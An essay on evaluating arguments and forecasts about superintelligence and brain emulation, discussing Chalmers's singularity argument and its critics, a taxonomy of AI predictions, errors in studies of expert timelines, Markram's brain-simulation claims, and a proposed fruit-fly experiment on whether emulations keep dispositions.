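Chalmers wanted to make anyone who rejected his conclusion say which premise was false. He partly succeeded, since three of the seven outright sceptics who published commentaries on his paper engaged with the argument in detail.

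One of them, the AI researcher Drew McDermott, objected that each improvement might be smaller than the last. If the first gain in intelligence is $\delta$ and every later gain is half the one before, the total is

$$\delta+\frac{\delta}{2}+\frac{\delta}{4}+\dots=2\delta$$

and the machines never get further than that, however many generations they design. Chalmers answered that his definitions require every step to be at least some fixed size. McDermott would therefore have to deny premise 3, which relies on the idea that a designer who is more intelligent by some amount can design a system that is more intelligent by the same amount. Chalmers admits he has no knockdown argument for this. But a reader can now see exactly what the two men disagree about.

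Massimo Pigliucci, the critic of uploading, heard Chalmers present an early version of the argument in a talk. On his blog, Rationally Speaking (2009), he complained that when someone asked what a defeater was, Chalmers named almost any obstacle that people or nature could create. Pigliucci wrote that without a list of defeaters, the argument amounts only to the claim that something is true unless something else proves it false.

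Chalmers's published version does sort the defeaters into situational ones, such as catastrophes and resource shortages, and motivational ones, such as a decision not to build more intelligent successors. That helps, but if there were still no AI++ in 2500, a defender could say that people had lost interest. A stricter version would require forecasters to list the defeaters in advance and estimate how likely each one is.

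An argument with clear premises can still prove too much, meaning that the same reasoning would also establish something its author doesn't accept. Prinz (2013), in *Singularity and Inevitable Doom*, makes this objection to Chalmers's argument for a singularity. If the argument is right, he says, the singularity has probably happened already. Superintelligent beings would run many simulated worlds, so simulated people would far outnumber unsimulated ones, and we would probably be among the simulated. Prinz adds that our creators would probably destroy us before we could build a superintelligent AI (AI++) that threatened them.

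Chalmers replies that superintelligent scientists would probably run millions of simulations at once, leave them running overnight and look only at the statistics. An unobserved simulation would pose little danger to them, so they would have little reason to destroy it. If they did destroy us, that would be a catastrophe, which is one of his defeaters. This answers the prediction of doom fairly well, but not the claim that the singularity has already happened. Showing that an argument proves too much works only against someone who rejects the extra conclusion, and Chalmers may not find this one absurd, since he has some sympathy for the simulation argument.

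A better example came from a teacher in an audience at Berkeley. The statistician I. J. Good had argued in 1965 that a machine better than us at designing machines would design a still better one, and so on, leading to an "intelligence explosion". The teacher applied the same argument to teaching. A superteacher could teach even better teachers, so there should be a "teaching explosion". Nobody expects one, so anyone who accepts Good's argument has to explain how designing machines differs from teaching. Chalmers suggests that a teacher who is 10% better may not produce pupils who are 10% better at teaching, and that the limits of the human brain would eventually slow progress.

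### Ask what kind of prediction it is and what supports it

Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2014), in *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, count any statement about future AI as a prediction if evidence could show it to be false. They sort predictions into four types:

| Type | What it claims | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Timeline | Something will happen by a certain date | A machine will pass for a person in conversation by 2000 |
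| Scenario | If certain conditions hold, a certain outcome will follow | Human-level AI that is cheap and easy to copy will cause mass unemployment |
| Plan | A certain method will achieve a certain goal | Scanning a human brain and simulating the scan will produce AI |
| Issue or general statement | Some or all approaches to AI share a certain problem or feature | AIs of most designs will behave in certain dangerous ways |

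Predictions can also be judged by what supports them. A forecaster may have a model of the causes at work, or may only extend a trend, such as Moore's law, the long-running growth in the number of transistors on a chip. Some forecasters take an "outside view", grouping the case with similar past cases. Others rely on philosophical argument or on the judgement of experts or non-experts.

Expert judgement is most reliable when experts see similar problems repeatedly, can break them into parts, and quickly learn whether they were right. AI forecasters have few of these advantages. Armstrong and colleagues also distinguish "grind", which needs only enough work and money, from "insight", which needs a new idea. Managers can often estimate how long grind will take, but nobody can say when someone will have the insight needed to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a mathematical conjecture from the nineteenth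 century.

Armstrong and colleagues apply the scheme to several famous predictions. One is the 1955 proposal by John McCarthy, Marvin Minsky, Nathaniel Rochester and Claude Shannon for a summer workshop at Dartmouth College on making machines use language, form concepts and improve themselves. The four men knew more about computers than almost anyone, had a plan that divided the problem into parts, and could point to earlier successes. Armstrong and colleagues judge that the proposal would have seemed the most reliable forecast available, yet it was very wrong.

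That verdict is a little harsh, because the proposal promised only "a significant advance" on one or more of the problems. But the organisers clearly underestimated the difficulty, since machines took more than sixty years to use language well. Armstrong and colleagues think the organisers relied on an informal understanding of words such as "concept" and so missed how complicated these abilities were. People who predict that an emulation will be "ambitious" or "kind" run a similar risk.

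Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher with no background in AI, attacked the field in a 1965 report. He used the outside view, pointing out that early successes had repeatedly led to grand claims and then to disappointment. He also explained why the programs of the time would struggle with ambiguous language. He was right about much of this, and for good reasons. But he also said that nobody could then do anything directly towards building intelligent machines. He suggested that success would eventually need something other than digital computers, although language models run on digital computers.

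Armstrong and colleagues divided Ray Kurzweil's 1999 predictions about life in 2009 into 172 statements and asked nine volunteers to grade them in random order. The volunteers judged a statement true or weakly true in 42% of their assessments and false or weakly false in 46%, and couldn't classify it in the rest. Armstrong and colleagues found this impressive because many of the predictions were quite specific. Reviews that Kurzweil commissioned had credited him with 102 out of 108 predictions in one case and 127 out of 147 in another. Armstrong and colleagues concluded that his method of extending trends in computing deserved more trust than his own judgement.

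They were less impressed by Kurzweil's "law of accelerating returns", which places evolution, technology and computing on a single accelerating curve. To test it, they imagined history going slightly differently. A meteor could have delayed the evolution of complex life by millions of years, or the ancient Greeks could have started a small industrial revolution. Either event would have changed the dates that the law is meant to explain. Moore's law passes the test more easily, because it is hard to imagine the last fifty years of technological civilization without rapid progress in computing.

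The Dartmouth and Dreyfus cases also show the main weakness of this standard. A careful reader in 1965 would have wrongly trusted the computer scientists over the philosopher. Armstrong and colleagues accept that their tools provide only weak evidence about who will be right.

### How experts compare with other people

The 2014 paper also repeats a mistaken finding from an earlier paper by Armstrong and Sotala, that experts' dates for human-level AI looked no different from anyone else's. Armstrong and Sotala had used 95 dated predictions and thought that one column of their spreadsheet separated experts from non-experts. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, found that the column recorded whether a prediction relied on expert authority. Several people, including Kurzweil, appeared on both sides of the comparison.

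Armstrong then divided the predictions made since 2000 by who had made them, and Grace published the result:

| Who made the prediction | AI in 10 to 25 years | AI in more than 75 years |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers working on AGI | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Everyone else | 13% | 50% |

The groups seem to differ, although the data are very sparse. People who choose to work on AGI probably expect it sooner than most, which may be why they chose the work. The table doesn't show which group is right.

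Sotala (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, a post with the same title as Grace's, accepted the correction but said that other evidence against expert timelines still stood. Sotala's evidence was that experts disagree widely, many of their past predictions have failed, and forecasting AI gives people little chance to learn from their mistakes. These seem fair reasons to distrust experts' dates, but they don't show that experts know no more than other people.

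Some of the failed forecasts that critics quote most often also need to be read in context. Muehlhauser (2016) did this for many early AI forecasts in work for the Open Philanthropy Project. Herbert Simon wrote that within twenty years machines would be capable of any work a man could do. But on the same page he expected people to keep an economic advantage in jobs that needed flexible movement or face-to-face contact, so he may not have meant human-level AI.

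The famous prediction that AI would match an average human in three to eight years comes from a 1970 magazine article that quoted Minsky, who denied saying it. The article also greatly exaggerated what a robot could do and called Alan Turing "Ronald". Minsky was an optimist, since he wrote in 1967 that the problem of creating AI would be "substantially solved" within a generation. But in a 1972 survey of 67 computer scientists working in or near the field, about three quarters expected adult human-level machines to take more than twenty years.

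Muehlhauser also warns against reading much into collections of old forecasts. In one he examined, about 70% of the forecasts came from the earliest AI scientists, a close-knit group of 1990s futurists, and people one interviewer questioned in 2011 and 2012, so a different search might have found a different pattern. He thinks Dreyfus's report would have persuaded him in 1965, but he can't be sure because he already knew how things turned out when he read it.

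### Put limits on thought experiments

Kathleen Wilkes, a philosopher at Oxford, argued in *Real People* (1988) that thought experiments about personal identity usually leave out the background. A physicist can imagine changing one thing while the rest of the world stays the same. But if people split in two like amoebae, much else would be different too, and philosophers who ask what we would say about such people don't tell us how often they split, whether they expect it, or what happens to their marriages. Wilkes thought our verdicts on such cases told us very little. She preferred real cases that already strain our idea of a person, such as patients whose surgeons have cut the main connection between the halves of the brain.

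Stories about copied minds often leave out details we would need to predict how the copy would behave. For example, a copy of a timid man might not be timid, depending on whether it has anything like adrenaline and what sort of world it wakes up in.

The philosopher Daniel Dennett suggested a way to deal with missing details. He called such cases "intuition pumps", because they are built to produce a particular reaction, and he used the term against Searle's Chinese room. Following Douglas Hofstadter, he advised readers to treat an imagined case as a machine with knobs, turn each knob, and see whether they still have the same intuition. For the timid man, they might try these:

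- **Backups:** someone saves the copy every night, so a fatal accident would cost it one day of memories.
- **Chemistry:** the simulated body has no adrenaline and its heart never races.
- **Speed:** the copy runs a thousand times faster than the people around it, so nobody can startle it.
- **Company:** the copy lives with a hundred others exactly like it.

Someone who was sure at the start may be less sure after two or three of these. The first intuition seems to depend on the copy's circumstances being much like the man's, and the argument that a copied brain keeps human dispositions depends on this too.

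Wilkes's complaint is too strong if it rules out every case with missing details. In Chalmers's story of replacing neurons one by one, we don't know what tools the surgeons use, and it doesn't seem to matter. A missing detail is a problem only if filling it in differently would change the verdict, and varying the details is a way to find out. But people can vary only the details they think of, and an intuition that survives every change is still only an intuition. Whether a copied man would be timid depends on what the copy does, which nobody can observe by imagining it.

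### Do not treat "if" as "when"

The philosopher Alfred Nordmann criticised what he called speculative ethics in *If and Then* (2007), an article mainly about nanotechnology. He said that writers begin by supposing that some technology might become possible, then treat that possibility as a fact about the future and insist that its consequences need attention now. Nordmann regarded ethical concern as a scarce resource and thought people were wasting it on incredible futures instead of examining real developments.

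Writers on uploading can easily lose track of how likely it is. Someone might say that if companies could copy people, the copies might suffer, so parliaments must decide now what rights to give them. It is reasonable to think the copies might suffer, but parliaments need to decide now only if copying is likely enough, and near enough, for a decision now to be useful. A writer who thinks there is a 33% chance of a workforce of copied minds should still be using that figure at the end of the argument.

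Rebecca Roache replied to this kind of criticism in *Ethics, Speculation, and Values* (2008). She argued that if ethicists avoided every scenario that seemed too speculative, science would have to proceed without ethical guidance, and people would lose some promising ways to deal with existing problems.

Chalmers makes a similar point in reply to McDermott and Dennett, who had both said that other subjects deserved more attention. He writes that the singularity may matter even if nuclear war or our dependence on the internet matters more. If there is a 1% chance of a singularity in the next century, he argues, at least a hundred people should be thinking hard about it. That would leave thousands to think about the internet and millions to think about the environment.

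This is a good answer to the charge of wasting attention, at least on that scale. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people work directly on brain emulation. But Chalmers only supposes the 1%, and someone could suppose the same for many other strange futures. Nordmann's standard has the opposite weakness. Laws and safety research take years, so people who wait until a technology is clearly coming may start too late. The standard is more useful for checking the wording of an argument than for deciding which subjects to study.

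### Markram's ten-year brain

The neuroscientist Henry Markram directed the Blue Brain Project in Switzerland, which aimed to simulate brain tissue in great detail. At the end of his TEDGlobal talk, *A brain in a supercomputer*, Markram (2009) told the audience that "it is not impossible to build a brain" and added, "We can do it within 10 years". He said that if the project succeeded, it would send a hologram to talk to them.

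People often quote this as a promise to build a human brain, which is a fair reading. Markram didn't say "human" in that sentence, and Film Platform's (2024) transcript of the documentary *In Silico* has "the brain" where the other transcript has "a brain". But he had opened the talk by saying that his mission was to build a detailed computer model of the human brain, and a talking hologram also suggests a human brain rather than a rat's.

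In January 2013 the European Commission chose Markram's Human Brain Project for one of two grants of about a billion euros each. National Geographic's *Will We Ever… Simulate the Brain?* reported that many neuroscientists were in an uproar about the idea. According to ArtsJournal's *Ten Years Ago A Neuroscientist Said He Could Build A Human Brain*, they had doubted Markram from the start, and his plan to build upwards from individual neurons seemed absurd to many of them.

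The projects did produce some science. In 2015 Blue Brain published a model of about 31,000 neurons from a young rat's cortex, which reproduced several activity patterns that experimenters had seen in real tissue. Later versions included more than four million neurons. The Human Brain Project, which cost about €600 million and ended in 2023, produced brain atlases and shared computing tools. Neither project built a human brain, which has roughly 2.8 million times as many neurons as the 2015 model.

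Writing out the premises would have exposed part of the problem. Markram said that simulating the cortex needed only a handful of equations and a very big computer. By his figures, each neuron needed the power of a laptop, and his supercomputer could run a piece of cortex with 10,000 neurons. A human brain has 8.6 million times as many, so the number of times computing power would have to double is

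$$\log_2(8.6\times10^{6})\approx 23$$

If computing power doubled every two years, it would take about 46 years to reach the level Markram needed to simulate a human brain. In ten years it would grow only 32-fold. Markram could have bought more machines or used simpler neurons, as a Fudan University team did in 2024 when it simulated 86 billion of them. But that model lacked the wiring of an actual brain.

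Asking what supported the prediction would have exposed the larger error. Markram's plan included a date that rested on his own judgement. Nobody had built a working model of a whole mammal's brain, so he had no feedback on how long one would take. The plan also mixed routine work with problems that needed new insight. More staff and bigger computers could extend his catalogue of rat neurons, but they couldn't show how a whole human brain was connected or what else a model would need before it could talk.

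Muehlhauser quotes Claude Shannon as writing in 1963 that even with ten billion circuit elements, people would not know how to connect them to simulate a brain. Dreyfus used the term "first step fallacy" for the general mistake of assuming that early progress will eventually lead to the goal. *The Singularity, or How I Learned to Stop Worrying and Love AI* illustrates it with a monkey that gets a little nearer the moon by climbing a tree but can never reach it that way.

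Armstrong and colleagues might not have caught all of this. They thought whole brain emulation was one of the few predictions whose supporters had made a convincing case that grind (hard work and resources, without new insights) would be enough. A reader using their scheme would still have had to ask whether grind would be enough for Markram's plan in particular, and for the step from rat tissue to a person.

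Another reason for caution is that the forecasts that reach the public are likely to be more optimistic than most experts' views, because a bold date attracts media coverage and money. The documentary's director, Noah Hutton, had given up on making a film about neuroscience because every scientist he could find said that the deepest answers might be centuries away. He changed his mind after seeing Markram's talk.

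### Turning a claim about dispositions into an experiment

The claim "an emulation would have human dispositions" is hard to test because it doesn't specify which dispositions, how detailed the emulation is, or what result would count against it. Armstrong and colleagues recommend looking for a testable claim even in very abstract arguments. From the intuitions behind the Chinese room, they derived the prediction that a team building AI from brain-like parts would have an advantage over one using ordinary programming. So far, language models running on ordinary chips count against this prediction. Armstrong and colleagues also warn against choosing a version of a claim that makes it conveniently easy or hard to refute.

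Researchers can't yet test the claim on people, but they could test a version of it on fruit flies. A modest version concerns a disposition that all flies share. A hungry fly will accept weaker sugar than a fly that has just eaten. The claim would then be:

*A model built from a fly's connectome, with a stated list of hormones and body signals and no training on feeding, will accept weaker sugar after a simulated day without food than after a meal.*

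The researchers must not set the firing of the taste neurons by hand, as Shiu and colleagues did to represent appetite. If the starved model is as choosy as the fed one, the claim is false for models of that kind.

A more demanding version concerns individual character. Biologists at Harvard have found that some fruit flies tend to turn left in a maze and others right, and that each fly keeps its preference for a long time. This is a very small piece of temperament, but it is easy to measure. An experiment could go like this:

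1. One team records the turns of twenty flies with strong preferences and keeps the results secret.
2. Another team maps each fly's brain and nerve cord, then builds twenty models by the same written method, without seeing the results.
3. Each model walks through a simulated maze many times, in a body that is the same on both sides.
4. The teams compare each model's preferred side with that of the fly it copies.

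Someone guessing would be right about ten times. The chance of guessing at least fifteen correctly is

$$\sum_{k=15}^{20}\binom{20}{k}\left(\frac{1}{2}\right)^{20}\approx 0.02$$

If the method captured the preference and was right 90% of the time, it would have only about a 1% chance of getting fewer than fifteen correct. The teams could agree beforehand that fifteen or more correct would support the claim and fewer would count against it. They should also run each model with its connections shuffled, to check that any success comes from the fly's own wiring.

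This would take too much work to do today. People spent 38.6 working years correcting a single map of a fly's brain and cord, so correcting twenty maps would take more than 770 at that rate. The hunger test needs only one map, so researchers could run it much sooner.

If the models failed, a supporter of emulation could reasonably say that they had left out something important, such as a neuropeptide, provided the supporter named the missing part and predicted that adding it would fix the result. But if the supporter answered every failure by asking for more unspecified detail, no experiment could ever count against the claim. Pigliucci accused Chalmers of using defeaters in this way.

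Success with flies wouldn't show that a copied person would keep their temperament or loyalties. Moving straight from flies to people would repeat Markram's mistake. The next step might be to test whether a model of a particular mouse avoids open spaces as much as the mouse did, and whether it still does after a simulated month of new experience.
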